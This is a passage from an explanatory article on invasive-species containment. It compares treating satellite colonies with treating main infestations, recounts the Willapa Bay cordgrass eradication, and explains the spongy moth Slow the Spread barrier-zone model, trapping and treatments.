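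Reducing the seed supply is a cheaper way to act on the source than removing the plants, but Grevstad found that it often achieved little. Stopping all seed production for 20 years in an infestation that had already spread for 20 years left the occupied area only 7.4 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Starting after 10 years of spread reduced the area by 43 percent. By year 20, patches were already growing all over the mudflat, and their expansion mattered more than new seedlings. Cutting off the supply of colonies therefore works best before many satellites exist, or after crews have removed them.

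If crews treat a main infestation, where they start can matter. Grevstad simulated a long meadow that could not expand on one side because it bordered native marsh. Crews who worked outward from the marsh opened a new edge from which the grass could grow back. At the lowest level of effort, 200 square meters a year, they did not shrink the meadow at all. With the same yearly effort, crews who started at the outer edge or at one end cleared it in 14 to 16 years.

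Human transport can also make the main infestation a better target. Busy ports, for instance, send out and receive many boats that may carry aquatic species. *Spatial heterogeneities of human-mediated dispersal vectors accelerate the range expansion of invaders* models this kind of spread and suggests reducing movement between the areas with the most traffic. Measures such as treating ballast water can do this without removing every animal in the port.

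Similarly, *A Landscape Approach to Invasive Species Management*, a simulation study of rabbits in Australia, favors targeting centrally located populations when some populations have many more connections than others. Where rabbits are spread evenly, as in much of their Australian range, choosing targets carefully makes less difference. Distance from the main infestation is therefore a poor guide to which populations to target when invaders travel mainly through a few hubs.

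### Counting damage and search costs

Moody and Mack measured success by the area an invader occupies, but an agency may care more about the harm the invader does. If every invaded square kilometer suffers the same damage, clearing one brings the same immediate benefit wherever it is, and the geometric argument for removing satellite colonies first still holds. That argument is weaker if the main infestation is denser or covers more valuable land, or if young colonies take years to become harmful, as those of the spongy moth can.

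Two studies, by Whittle and colleagues (2007) and Blackwood and colleagues (2010), included such damage in the calculation. Whittle and colleagues' paper, *Optimal control for management of an invasive plant species*, used a mathematical method that finds the best schedule of effort over time. Panetta and Cacho report in *Designing weed containment strategies* (2014) that both studies favored treating the main infestation and the satellites together. Panetta and Cacho knew of no other studies that compared the two targets and counted damage.

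*Controlling Established Invaders* (Epanchin-Niell and Hastings 2010) reviews the economics of managing invasions and concludes that managers should count both the damage and the costs of control. As Panetta and Cacho summarize the review, the choice of target depends on how fast each population grows, how many colonists it sends out, and how much it costs to find and control. Epanchin-Niell and Hastings acknowledged that managers often do not know these quantities well.

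The direction of spread also matters. Epanchin-Niell and Wilen (2010), in *Optimal control of spatial-dynamic processes*, found that control should slow an invasion where it is heading toward the greatest potential long-term damage. If two satellites are the same size, crews should therefore treat the one next to a large, vulnerable forest before the one surrounded by unsuitable land, even though the two have equal priority in the geometric model.

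The labor of searching can outweigh all of these considerations. Panetta and Cacho estimated how many hours a year crews would need to search a barrier zone around an infestation of weeds. The search area had to catch 99 percent of the seeds, and crews had to find 99 percent of the plants within it. Crews had to cover about 2,000 hectares if the median seed landed 40 meters from its parent, and about 12,700 hectares if it landed 100 meters away, because the area grows with the square of the distance. For plants detectable from about 10 meters, the work rose from 2,600 hours a year to 16,300, or from one or two full-time workers to eight or nine.

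For some trees whose seeds travel inside birds, the estimate was about 130,000 hours a year, the work of 68 full-time employees. Panetta and Cacho therefore advise against barrier zones for species that birds or large wild mammals disperse. They also advise against trying to eradicate outlying colonies of weeds that mature quickly and have long-lived seeds, because crews would have to return for many years. Preventing those colonies from producing seed can still stop them from spreading.

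### Cordgrass in Willapa Bay

The cordgrass campaign in Willapa Bay is a useful real case because managers eventually treated both the meadows and the outlying patches. The grass arrived accidentally in the late 1800s in packing material from the East Coast. It covered about 170 hectares in 1984 and more than 3,400 by 2003. Grevstad estimated that crews working as much as they did in 2003 could have cleared the 1984 infestation in about half a season.

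Early control was too weak to keep up with the grass's growth. From 1997 to 2001, crews treated 180 to 360 hectares a year, according to the *Spartina Eradication Program 2006 Progress Report* (Murphy, Taylor and Phillips, 2007). Much of the grass survived treatment. At the 17 percent annual growth that state officials measured in the 1990s, an infestation of 3,400 hectares would add about 580 hectares in a year.

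In 2003 crews treated about 2,430 hectares, more than three times as much as the year before. Washington State Magazine's *Lonely, Beautiful, and Threatened Willapa Bay* (2004) describes tractors spraying the meadows while crews in airboats sprayed smaller patches nearer the tide line. About 970 of the hectares treated that year were in the bay's largest meadow. Managers therefore attacked the main infestation before they had cleared the outlying patches.

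The next year they began using imazapyr, a herbicide that needs less drying time between tides than their previous one. The campaign then spread across the bay, and in 2006 crews treated every known site for the first time. The table combines figures from Murphy and colleagues with those in the Washington State Department of Agriculture's *Spartina Eradication Program 2008 Progress Report* (2009). "Solid area" means the ground the grass would cover if all the plants stood together.

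| Year | Solid area treated | Total area in which crews treated grass | Share covered by grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 2,430 ha | 4,050 ha | 60% |
| 2004 | 2,310 ha | 5,260 ha | 44% |
| 2005 | 2,020 ha | 8,090 ha | 25% |
| 2006 | 1,270 ha | 10,100 ha | 13% |
| 2008 | 90 ha | 9,800 ha | 1% |

By 2008 the meadows had broken up into scattered plants. Crews used less herbicide but needed more people, because helicopters and large machines could no longer do most of the work. Patten, O'Casey and Metzger (2017), in *Large-Scale Chemical Control of Smooth Cordgrass (Spartina alterniflora) in Willapa Bay, WA*, put the total cost over three decades at more than $30 million.

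The outcome fits Taylor and Hastings's finding that a large budget can justify an early attack on dense areas. It does not show that this order was best, because the amount of work and the herbicide changed at almost the same time. Patten and colleagues credit imazapyr with the first real progress. Buhle, Feist and Hilborn (2012), in *Population dynamics and control of invasive Spartina alterniflora*, fitted a model to data on the grass and found that removing the smallest patches first gave the best chance of eradication. They also found that success required effort above a sharp threshold, which would help explain why the modest programs before 2003 achieved so little.

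The last plants have been the hardest to remove. Patten and colleagues surveyed salt marshes in 2008 and 2009 and estimated that crews found an average of 68 percent of the plants after two passes in a season. Only 53 percent of the sprayed plants that the researchers marked died completely. Crews could still find missed plants later. In one comparison, they found 41 percent of the plants in the first year and 77 percent of the missed ones in the second.

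Managers also could not rely on isolated plants to die out by themselves. In 2010, a patch one meter across produced about 5,000 seeds that germinated. Patten and colleagues found that small patches could produce viable seed even several kilometers from any similar plants, so one overlooked patch could undo years of progress.

By 2016 crews in Willapa Bay were finding fewer than 1,400 plants a year. Patten and colleagues calculated that eradication would take until 2035 if the number fell by 35 percent a year, or until 2024 if it fell by 64 percent. Both forecasts assumed that crews would find every mature plant that produced viable seed.

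Across Washington State, several kinds of invasive cordgrass have since increased slightly. Morning Ag Clips' *State continues quest to eradicate invasive Spartina in June* (2022) put the remaining area at about 0.8 hectares. It was 2.7 hectares in 2024, according to PNW Ag Network's *WSDA Gearing Up to Fight Spartina Again*, and 2.6 hectares in 2025, according to KIRO 7 (2026), a Seattle television station. Crews treated more than 21,000 plants in 2024 and more than 29,000 in 2025. These areas are tiny compared with the 3,600 hectares or more of 2003, but 122 of the 202 sites in the state that have been infested still have cordgrass.

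### A rule for choosing

Recent advice from Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues still favors working from the front toward the core, which they conclude is generally best for preventing reinvasion. But they recommend dividing effort among the front, the satellites and the main infestation according to how much each contributes to spread and what resources are available.

In practice, an agency can estimate how much future invasion and damage each dollar would prevent in each place. The estimate should include the cost of searching and any new colonies that the place would go on to found. The models and the Willapa Bay campaign support four working rules:

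- Treat satellites first if crews can find them at a reasonable cost and the main infestation is too large to remove.
- Treat the main infestation first if it supplies most new colonies and the agency has enough money to remove it within a few years.
- Treat both if the budget allows eradication, or if the main infestation is already doing serious damage.
- If satellites are too costly to find, spend the money on reducing the number of colonists that leave the main infestation.

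The first rule fits the spongy moth, because crews can find its satellites with scent traps but cannot clear its main infestation.

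## Predicting how far a barrier zone will slow the front

Moody and Mack's geometry shows why removing satellite colonies slows an invasion, but an agency also needs to know by how many kilometers a year. Removing every satellite would not stop the spongy moth, because caterpillars would still drift into the next stand of trees. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues estimated this local spread at about 2 km a year, whereas the moth advanced 21 km a year between 1960 and 1990. A barrier zone could therefore prevent at most about nine-tenths of the spread. The actual reduction depends on where colonies start, how fast they grow and how many of them crews eliminate.

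### The colony-founding model

The standard prediction comes from Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Model of slowing the spread of gypsy moth*. In their model the front advances because colonies start ahead of it, grow and merge. The model has two inputs:

- *b*(*x*) is the number of colonies that start each year, per square kilometer, at a distance of *x* km ahead of the front.
- *n*(*a*) is the number of insects in a colony *a* years after it started.

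It also uses *K*, the density that defines the front, and assumes that the front moves at a constant speed *v*.

Consider a place that the front has just reached. The front was *va* km away from it *a* years ago, so colonies were then starting there at the rate *b*(*va*). Each of those colonies now contains *n*(*a*) insects. Colonies of that age therefore contribute *b*(*va*) × *n*(*a*) to the density of insects, and adding up the contributions of all ages gives the total density. At the front that total is *K*:

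∫₀^∞ *b*(*va*) *n*(*a*) d*a* = *K*

Only one value of *v* satisfies this equation. If *v* were higher, the front would reach places before their colonies had grown enough to raise the density to *K*. If *v* were lower, places ahead of the front would already have passed *K*.

Sharov derives the same equation in an online text, *12.3. Stratified Dispersal* (1999), and gives the form of both inputs. The founding rate *b*(*x*) falls linearly with distance, reaching zero at some maximum distance. Colonies grow exponentially, so *n*(*a*) = *n*₀e^(*ga*), where *n*₀ is the initial number of insects and *g* is the growth rate. *K* is the carrying capacity, the highest density the habitat can support. The founding rate counts only colonies that take hold, so the Allee threshold affects the model by lowering *b*.

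Sharov and Liebhold represent a barrier zone by setting *b* to zero beyond a chosen distance from the front, as if crews eliminated every colony that started there.

### A simplified case

The equation is easier to solve if colonies start at the same rate *b* everywhere up to *D* km ahead of the front, and never farther away. The oldest colonies at the front are then *D*/*v* years old, and the integral becomes

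(*bn*₀/*g*) × (e^(*gD*/*v*) − 1) = *K*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* = *gD* / ln(1 + *gK*/(*bn*₀))

In an invented example, colonies start up to 100 km ahead of the front, with one new colony a year per 100 square kilometers. Each begins with ten moths and grows fivefold every year, so *g* is about 1.61. Mapmakers draw the front where the density reaches 200 moths per square kilometer. The logarithm is then 8.08, so the front moves at 161/8.08, or 19.9 km a year.

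Dividing the logarithm by *g* gives five years, the time the colonies take to fill the land to the density *K*. The front covers the 100 km in that time. If crews eliminate every colony more than 50 km ahead of the front, the remaining colonies still need five years to fill the land, but the front covers only 50 km in that time, which halves its speed.

Distant colonies matter so much because they have the longest time to multiply before the front arrives. Without a barrier zone, 98 percent of the moths at the front in this example belong to colonies that started more than 50 km ahead of it. The table compares the barrier zone with measures that reduce the number of new colonies equally at every distance, as a quarantine might.

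| Change | Spread rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 km a year | – |
| Half as many colonies start at every distance | 18.4 km a year | 8% |
| One-tenth as many colonies start at every distance | 15.5 km a year | 22% |
| Crews eliminate every colony beyond 50 km | 10.0 km a year | 50% |

Halving the number of colonies everywhere prevents as many colonies as the barrier zone eliminates, but it slows the front by only 8 percent. The remaining colonies in the outer half soon make up for the missing ones, because each multiplies fivefold every year.

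### When distant colonies are rarer

A barrier zone achieves less if few colonies start far from the front. With Sharov's straight-line decline, from a rate of *b*₀ at the front to zero at a distance *D*, the equation becomes

(e^*u* − 1 − *u*)/*u* = *gK*/(*b*₀*n*₀), where *u* = *gD*/*v*

The equation can't be rearranged to give *v*, but a computer can find it by trial and error. Suppose the same number of colonies start as in the earlier example, but the rate at which they start falls from one a year per 50 square kilometers at the front to zero 100 km away. Without a barrier zone, the front would then move at 16.7 km a year. The next table shows how much a barrier zone would slow it.

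| Crews eliminate every colony beyond | Reduction if founding is even | Reduction if founding declines |
|---|---|---|
| 75 km | 25% | 15% |
| 50 km | 50% | 39% |
| 25 km | 75% | 68% |

Distant colonies still have a disproportionate effect when founding declines. Only a quarter of colonies start beyond 50 km, but eliminating them slows the front by 39 percent.

Sharov and Liebhold predicted that the Slow the Spread pilot project would reduce the spread rate by 54 percent, close to the 59 percent decline they measured in the Appalachians after 1990. In the invented example with declining founding, crews would have to eliminate every colony more than about 37 km ahead of the front to achieve a 54 percent reduction.

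The agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the model appeared eight years after the front had begun to slow. Sharov also simulated the invasion on a grid of cells, with random long jumps, local movement and yearly population growth, and the barrier zone had a similar effect. The simulation is a useful check on the equation, which uses average densities and leaves out chance.

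When the program went national, Sharov, Leonard and colleagues expected it to at least halve the area the moth newly invaded each year, from about 40,400 square kilometers to 20,200 or less.

### Where to concentrate the work

In a companion study, Sharov and colleagues used data from the central Appalachians to look for the cheapest way to run a barrier zone. Costs were lowest when trap density and eradication work both decreased with distance from the front.

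This result is compatible with the importance of distant colonies. A distant colony does more to speed up the front than a nearby one, but distant land has fewer colonies, so a trap there is less likely to detect one. Crews probably also have more time to find a distant colony. If the front moves at 10 km a year, it takes nine years to reach a colony 90 km ahead, so crews who miss the colony while it is small may still find it a few years later.

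The companion model's results were most sensitive to *D*, the maximum distance at which colonies can start. The simplified formula suggests why. Speed is proportional to *D*, so raising *D* by 20 percent makes the front 20 percent faster, whereas doubling the founding rate, which is inside the logarithm, makes it only 9 percent faster. *D* is also hard to measure because it depends on the rarest jumps.

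The program set up two adjoining strips. The inner strip, next to the main infestation, is about 70 km wide, and crews there set traps mainly to measure the spread rate and carry out few treatments. The outer strip, called the action area, is about 100 km wide. *Cost Analysis and Biological Ramifications for Implementing the Gypsy Moth Slow the Spread Program* (Tobin 2008) reports that managers chose these widths because Sharov and Liebhold had found that most new colonies started within those distances of the main infestation.

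Newer models let a computer choose where to treat. The method in *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* starts with a guess at how moth density rises from the uninvaded land to the main infestation. It calculates the cheapest treatment that would hold a front of that shape to a target speed. It then alters the shape slightly, keeps any change that lowers the cost, and repeats until no small change lowers it further. Running the search at different target speeds shows which speed has the lowest combined cost of treatment and damage.

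Lampert and Liebhold (2023), in *Optimizing the use of suppression zones for containment of invasive species*, found that the best plan often included eradication in land the invader had not yet occupied. Under some conditions it also included a suppression zone, a strip next to the main infestation where treatment thins the population without eliminating it. In their 2026 model of the spongy moth, the cheapest plans used mating disruption in sparse populations near the uninvaded land and pesticides in denser populations near the front, with little overlap. Combining the two methods around gaps in the moth's host trees made containment considerably cheaper.

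How far the moth travels in a year remains uncertain, even with better optimization. The 2024 model takes its values from earlier studies, which put the typical yearly dispersal distance anywhere from 2.5 to 20 km. All else being equal, the front's speed in the model is proportional to this distance. The model may therefore be more reliable for comparing treatment plans than for predicting a spread rate in kilometers a year.

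### Spread rates at different budgets

Tobin estimated how quickly the moth would spread if the program had less money. Tobin kept the combined width of the two strips at 170 km and narrowed the action area from its inner edge, so crews would still eliminate the most distant colonies but leave more of the nearer ones alone. The costs include federal and state contributions.

| Width of action area | Yearly cost | Predicted spread rate | 95% confidence interval |
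|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | $13.0 million | 4.9 km a year | 2.2–7.7 |
| 80 km | $10.2 million | 7.8 km a year | 5.1–10.6 |
| 60 km | $7.0 million | 10.7 km a year | 8.0–13.5 |
| 40 km | $4.8 million | 13.6 km a year | 10.9–16.4 |

Over 20 years, the front would advance about 174 km less with the widest of these zones than with the narrowest. Meeting the program's goal of less than 7.8 km a year would require an action area slightly more than 80 km wide. An 80-km zone would cost $10.2 million a year, about what the program spent annually on average between 2000 and 2020.

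Most of the savings come from treating less land. Treatment costs fall from $7.0 million a year with a 100-km action area to $0.9 million with a 40-km one, because crews do much of their spraying near the inner edge. Trapping costs fall from $3.7 million to $1.6 million. Fixed costs such as salaries and data management stay at $2.3 million, so their share of the budget rises from 18 percent to 48 percent.

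Narrowing the action area from 100 to 80 km seems to save less than it would add in damage. It would save $2.8 million a year, or about $70 million in present value at a 4 percent discount rate, but the front would advance 2.9 km a year faster. With the 2,000-km front and $50 of yearly damage per square kilometer in the earlier invented example, the extra damage would have a present value of about $181 million.

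The predicted spread rates are less certain than the costs. Tobin had rates measured under the full program from 2000 to 2006 and two estimates of the rate without a program, 17 and 21.7 km a year. Nobody had data for a zone of intermediate width, so Tobin fitted a straight line between the two extremes. The confidence intervals reflect the scatter of the data around this line but not the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

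In the colony-founding model, the relationship is a straight line only if colonies start at the same rate at every distance. If fewer start farther out, clearing the outermost part of the zone slows the front less. In the invented example, eliminating the colonies in the outermost quarter slowed the front by 15 percent instead of 25. Tobin's line may therefore overstate what a narrow zone would achieve, and cuts to the program would then be even more harmful.

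### A front that moves in surges

The model assumes that the front moves at a constant speed, but the spongy moth advances in surges. The predicted speed is therefore best read as an average over several years. A single year's advance could be far above or below it even if the prediction is right.

Surges also raise doubts about leaving the main infestation untreated. In the simplified case, reducing the number of new colonies by 90 percent at every distance slows the front by only 22 percent, so suppressing the populations that colonists come from seems to achieve little. But the model in *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth* (Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues, 2006) suggested that suppressing population peaks along the edge of the range might greatly slow the invasion.

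The models differ in how they treat *b*. It is a fixed input in the colony-founding model, but in Johnson and colleagues' model it depends on population density at the front, because small groups of colonists usually die out. Lowering peak densities there could then prevent nearly all colonies from establishing, including distant ones.

If the front moves steadily, slowing it should bring the boundaries between dense and sparse populations closer together. When colonies grow at the rate *g* and the front approaches at the speed *v*, the density of moths falls tenfold with every 2.3*v*/*g* km ahead of the front. In the simplified case, that distance is about 29 km at the original speed and 14 km once the barrier zone has halved the speed. Tobin reports that researchers have found this compression in trap records as well as in theory. However, any model with a steady front and exponential growth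 would predict it, so the finding does not favor this model over other such models.

### Colonies that crews miss

The model's most optimistic assumption is that crews remove every colony in the barrier zone. In practice, they miss some colonies and fail to eliminate others at the first attempt. The table shows the simplified case again, with a barrier zone covering everything more than 50 km ahead of the front, but now with crews eliminating a random share of the zone's colonies each year.

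| Share of colonies eliminated each year | Spread rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.3 km a year | 8% |
| 50% | 16.7 km a year | 16% |
| 70% | 14.6 km a year | 27% |
| 90% | 11.6 km a year | 42% |
| 100% | 10.0 km a year | 50% |

Eliminating 30 percent of the colonies each year achieves very little here, although it reduced the area of satellites by 92 percent in the earlier example of repeated searches. The results differ because the radius of each surviving colony grew by a fixed distance each year in that example, whereas here the number of moths in each surviving colony multiplies by five. Crews would have to eliminate more than 80 percent of the colonies each year to stop the total number of moths in the colonies founded in a given year from rising.

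Real crews probably do better than the table suggests, because a colony that survives for several years grows larger and easier to find. Even so, a barrier zone against a fast-growing invader needs a high success rate.

In *The role of barrier zones in controlling invasive species*, White and Hastings tested barrier zones in the laboratory, where they could repeat the same invasion many times. They used flour beetles in 96 small landscapes, each a row of six linked boxes. They put 75 adult beetles in the first box and followed the population for four generations. In each generation, the beetles had 48 hours to move between boxes, and then the researchers removed a set share of them from certain boxes.

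Removing 75 percent of the beetles from the first box alone did little to slow the spread. Widening the barrier generally helped more than raising the removal rate, but a three-box barrier worked little better than a two-box barrier. A few beetles reached the last box even under the most intensive treatment. Where the researchers had removed every beetle from the barrier, the ones that got past must have crossed it within a single 48-hour period.

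The results varied most under the weakest treatments. Every treatment, including no removal, left at least one landscape with no beetles in the last box. A weak program can therefore appear to succeed by luck, and North America has only one main spongy moth invasion on which to test a program. The beetles also moved only between neighboring boxes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rare long jumps that matter most in the colony-founding model.

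### Incoming males and uneven habitat

The model represents new arrivals as new colonies, but in some years large numbers of male spongy moths also fly or drift on their own from outbreak areas into the action area. Walter and Liebhold give a likely example from North Carolina in 2007, when low catches suddenly appeared fairly evenly across a broad area.

Males cannot start a colony alone, but they can rescue one that is too small to survive. In the earlier table on the Allee threshold, the smaller colony shrank from six females to four in its first year. If ten more males had arrived in time, 67 percent of the females would have mated, and the next generation would have had eight females.

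Incoming males also make colonies harder to find, because traps catch them as readily as local moths. They may interfere with treatment too. Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of Preventive Treatments in Low-Density Gypsy Moth Populations Using Pheromone Traps*, found that treatments worked better where moth counts outside the treated block were low compared with those inside it. A large influx can therefore raise the number of successful colonies and lower the share that crews eliminate, both of which speed up the front.

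Habitat also varies, but the model uses a single growth rate and a single founding rate. On the coastal plain of Virginia and North Carolina, hot summers have stopped the moth's advance or even pushed it back. In northern Wisconsin and Minnesota, the moth has reached high densities in places that researchers expected to be too cold for it. Broken forest also slows the spread, mainly because caterpillars that drift onto open land die. So even if a prediction based on data from the central Appalachians is right for that region, it may be wrong for other parts of the front.

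The program nevertheless applies largely the same criteria for choosing treatments throughout the action area. Walter and Liebhold point out that its managers have revised their decision rules many times, but chose only one feature, the original width of the action area, on evidence that it would make the program more effective. The managers could not compare later changes with what would have happened without them. Walter and Liebhold therefore recommend a detailed simulation that includes local conditions, chance and the effects of treatment, so that managers can test new rules before using them in the field.

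## Finding and treating the outlying colonies

A barrier zone slows a fast-growing invader only if crews eliminate most of the colonies in it every year. In the Slow the Spread program, this work follows the moth's yearly cycle. Crews set traps before the males fly, staff map the catches in autumn, and managers choose targets over the winter. Aircraft treat the chosen colonies in spring and summer, and more traps then show whether the treatment worked.

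### Setting the traps

Crews place the first scent traps in the south in late March and the last in the north in July, and collect them between August and October. Between 2000 and 2020 the program set about 68,000 traps a year, according to Coleman and Liebhold. It hires around 175 seasonal trappers, including teachers, college students and retirees.

The distance between traps depends on their purpose. The table shows the spacing since 2014.

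| Location | Distance between traps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner strip, half nearest the main infestation | 8 km | Measuring density and spread |
| Inner strip, half nearest the action area | 5 km | Measuring density and spread |
| Action area, inner 50 km | 2 km | Finding new colonies |
| Action area, outer 50 km | 3 km | Finding new colonies |
| Around a suspected colony | 1 km or 500 m, occasionally 250 m | Finding the colony's edges |

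Widely spaced traps are good enough in the inner strip because moth numbers there change gradually with distance. In the action area moths are rare and patchy, so a trap's catch is a poor guide to moth numbers a few kilometers away. From 2010 to 2020 the average trap caught 0.8 moths a year in the action area and 76 in the part of the inner strip nearest the main infestation.

Crews use small, sticky "delta" traps in most of the action area, but these work less well once they hold about a dozen moths. Traps shaped like milk cartons can hold hundreds, so crews use them where they expect large catches.

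A trap catches only a small share of the males around it. In a chapter of Coleman and Liebhold's review, Ksenia Onufrieva, an entomologist at Virginia Tech, describes experiments that measured this share. A male right beside a milk carton trap had a 37 percent chance of being caught, and the chance fell by half at about 26 meters. If it keeps falling roughly with the square of the distance, out to the 1,600 meters that Onufrieva takes as the farthest a male travels, a trap in an evenly infested forest would catch about as many males as live on 0.6 hectares. Each trap on a 2 km grid represents 400 hectares, so one trapped moth could mean more than 600 males in the area.

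Inspectors check about 13 percent of the traps each year, and nearly 99 percent of those pass. The most common faults include wrong labels, badly assembled traps and traps hung in the wrong place.

### Choosing the targets

Software uses the catches in the program's database to estimate the density of moths between traps. For instance, if one trap catches 4 moths and another 5 km away catches 16, the density probably reaches 10 moths per trap about halfway between them. Joining such points gives the 10-moth line, and the inner edge of the action area runs about 10 km ahead of it. Staff redraw both every year. *Methods for monitoring the spread of gypsy moth* (Sharov, Liebhold and Roberts, 1997) compared boundaries drawn at different densities in the Appalachians to find the one that varied least, and used 10 moths per trap as the threshold.

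The program's decision algorithm then searches the action area for places with higher catches than the surrounding land. It marks each one as a potential problem area, meaning a possible satellite colony. It flagged an average of 730 a year between 2000 and 2020.

The algorithm uses four indices to identify and rank these areas. Tobin explains that dense colonies far from the main infestation get the highest priority because they are likely to speed up the front the most, which fits the colony-founding model. For each area, the algorithm recommends treating it, leaving it alone, or setting a finer grid of traps to find its edges, which the program calls delimiting. The table gives averages for 2000–2020.

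| Recommendation | Share of flagged areas | Distance from the main infestation | Highest catch in one trap that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 44% | 18 km | 28 moths |
| Delimit | 27% | 43 km | 42 moths |
| Treat | 13% | 45 km | 92 moths |
| Trap again after a treatment | 9% | 31 km | 0 moths |

Managers added most of the remaining areas themselves in the program's early years. The areas that the algorithm does not recommend treating are much closer to the front than those it does, and the front will soon reach many of them anyway.

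Coleman and Liebhold report an average of 66 treatment recommendations a year, which is 9 percent of 730, not the 13 percent in the table. The 13 percent is probably an average of separate percentages for different regions or years.

State and federal managers use the algorithm's results as a starting point. Between October and December, they go through the maps together and decide what to treat, using their knowledge of the local forest. The program treated about 151 colonies a year, more than twice as many as the algorithm recommended. Coleman and Liebhold also report that managers' decisions agreed with its treatment recommendations 86 percent of the time. Both figures can be right if the 86 percent is the share of recommended treatments that managers carried out, which would leave out the colonies they treated without a recommendation.

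In recent years managers have cut $100,000 to $300,000 of planned treatments each winter to balance the budget. States write to landowners in and near the proposed blocks, invite public comments and prepare environmental assessments. The program's board approves the plan in mid-February, about two months before the first aircraft fly.

The treatments cover about 179,000 hectares a year, or 0.8 percent of the action area. The actual area is even smaller, because the program often counts a block twice if aircraft spray it twice.

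### Evidence that small colonies die out

Crews do not have to kill every moth in a colony, because a colony reduced below the Allee threshold will probably die out. Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put unmated females on tree trunks and later checked whether their eggs were fertile.

Sharov, Liebhold and Ravlin reported in 1995 that few females mated in newly invaded areas, where the moths were sparse, and that the share of females that mated was higher where nearby traps caught more males. Contarini and colleagues found the same relationship in 2009. Walter and Liebhold regard the two studies as evidence that failure to find a mate is an important cause of the Allee effect in this species.

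The number of males needed for half the females to mate varies widely. In 2013 Tobin and colleagues combined field data published between 1974 and 2010, and their middle estimate was about 207 males caught per trap in a season. The number was about seven under the conditions most favorable to mating and more than 700 under unfavorable ones.

These figures are probably lower than the share of wild females that eventually mate. In the program's trials, researchers collect each female after 24 hours, but a wild female has several days to mate. If her chance of mating were 10 percent a day, her chance over five days would be about 41 percent.

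However, late mating is less productive. In laboratory tests, females were less likely to lay fertile eggs if either partner was older, or if the male had already mated several times. A female in a sparse colony may therefore leave few offspring even if a male eventually finds her.

Records of whole colonies support the experiments and show regional differences. In 2006, Whitmire and Tobin found that colonies with low trap catches were more likely to persist from one year to the next in Wisconsin than elsewhere. In 2007, Tobin and colleagues found that the strength of the Allee effect varied along the front and that this variation affected the speed of the invasion.

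Contarini and colleagues found that females in sparse populations mated more often in northern Wisconsin than in Virginia and West Virginia. This is surprising because cold weather spreads the emergence of adult moths over a longer period and widens the gap between when males and females emerge, which should make mating harder. Males carried across Lake Michigan by storms may partly explain the higher mating rate.

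The landscape also affects mating. When Walter and colleagues released males in 2016, the moths traveled about as far in open fields as in forest but seldom left the forest for a field. That same year, Thompson and colleagues found that females just inside the forest edge mated more often, perhaps because males turned back there. Small woodlands separated by farmland can therefore be hard for the moth to colonize, even if they contain plenty of oaks.

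### Mating disruption and Btk

The program uses mating disruption, which works largely by leading males along false scent trails, on 88 percent of the area it treats. It treats the other 12 percent with insecticides, nearly all of it with the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* var. *kurstaki*, or Btk.

| | Mating disruption | Btk |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | June to mid-July, before the males fly | April and May, when caterpillars are young |
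| Usual target | Fewer than 60 moths per trap | More than 60 moths per trap, or egg masses or pupae found |
| Number of applications | One | One or two, the second after 7–10 days |
| Average treatment block | 2,029 hectares | 241 hectares, for blocks sprayed twice |
| Effect on other species | None known | Can kill the caterpillars of other moths and butterflies |

The hypothetical colony in the earlier Allee threshold table shows how a treatment that kills nothing can eliminate a population. Each mated female left two daughters, and the colony shrank if it had fewer than about ten females and ten males. Suppose a larger colony has 80 of each. Without treatment, nearly every female would mate, and the next generation would have about 160 females. The program requires that a scent product reduce mating by at least 95 percent. With that reduction, only about four females would mate, leaving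 eight daughters, and the colony would be below its threshold when the scent had gone.

If the colony had 200 females, ten would still mate. Their 20 daughters would exceed the threshold, and the colony would recover. Mating disruption therefore works only below a certain density, and a denser colony may need an insecticide first. Crews sometimes spray the dense center of a colony with Btk and use scent in the area around it.

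The moth density limit for mating disruption has risen as researchers have tested it. Program guidance once reserved it for areas with no more than 30 moths per trap in a season. From 2013 to 2015, researchers released males at different densities in treated plots in Virginia and found that the method failed above about 20 males per trap per day. Onufrieva converts this to a season's catch of about 62 moths per trap, probably in the year before treatment. Most treated colonies are well below either limit. Tobin found that 90 percent of the blocks treated with scent from 2000 to 2006 had fewer than 10 moths per trap.

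The required dose has fallen from 75 grams of active ingredient per hectare to 37.5 and then 15. Researchers also tried to save fuel by leaving 30-meter untreated gaps between the aircraft's passes, which worked at 37.5 grams per hectare but not at 15. Males fly for up to six weeks at a given place, and the program requires a product to work for at least eight weeks in case the timing is slightly off.

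Aircraft often have to avoid open water, military sites and sensitive habitats. Workers on foot can instead apply the scent to tree trunks with a caulking gun. In trials this reduced trap catches by more than 90 percent, but it took too much labor for large blocks and needed at least three times the aerial dose.

The Minnesota Department of Agriculture (2024) proposed spraying Btk at seven sites covering about 1,200 hectares in total and using mating disruption at 35 sites covering about 67,700 hectares. On average, the mating disruption sites were more than ten times as large as the Btk sites.

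### Judging the treatments

After each treatment, crews set a fine grid of traps in the block. If they used an insecticide, they can do this the same summer, because it kills caterpillars before the males would fly. After mating disruption they have to wait until the next year, because the scent in the air keeps males from finding either females or traps.

The program scores the results with an index that Sharov and colleagues introduced in their 2002 evaluation of treatments. The index measures the proportional change in the moth population, using trap catches from before and after treatment. Depending on the score, the program counts the treatment as a full success, a partial success or a failure.

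From 2002 to 2020, an average of 91 percent of mating disruption treatments and 81 percent of insecticide treatments fully or partially succeeded. The lowest annual rates were 84 percent for mating disruption, in 2004, and 64 percent for insecticides, in 2008.

These averages don't compare the two methods fairly, because managers use insecticides against denser colonies. Those colonies also tend to be closer to the front, where more moths arrive from outside. Sharov and colleagues compared the methods more directly, using 266 treated blocks. They concluded that mating disruption was more effective than Btk against sparse populations, judging by the index and by how often crews had to treat the same area again.

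The success rates are also a poor guide to the share of all colonies that crews eliminate, which is what matters in the colony-founding model. They leave out colonies that nobody found or treated, and they include partial successes, after which some moths may survive.

Leftover scent may make mating disruption look better than it is. In experiments, the plastic flakes that the program used until 2016 still reduced trap catches by 50 to 70 percent a year after treatment. A colony that survived could therefore seem to have shrunk by more than half. The scent probably came from the flakes themselves, because the effect disappeared when researchers removed the scent dispensers at the end of the first season. The liquid product now in use has a weaker effect in the second year. Onufrieva thinks it is still unclear how much leftover scent distorts the program's scores.

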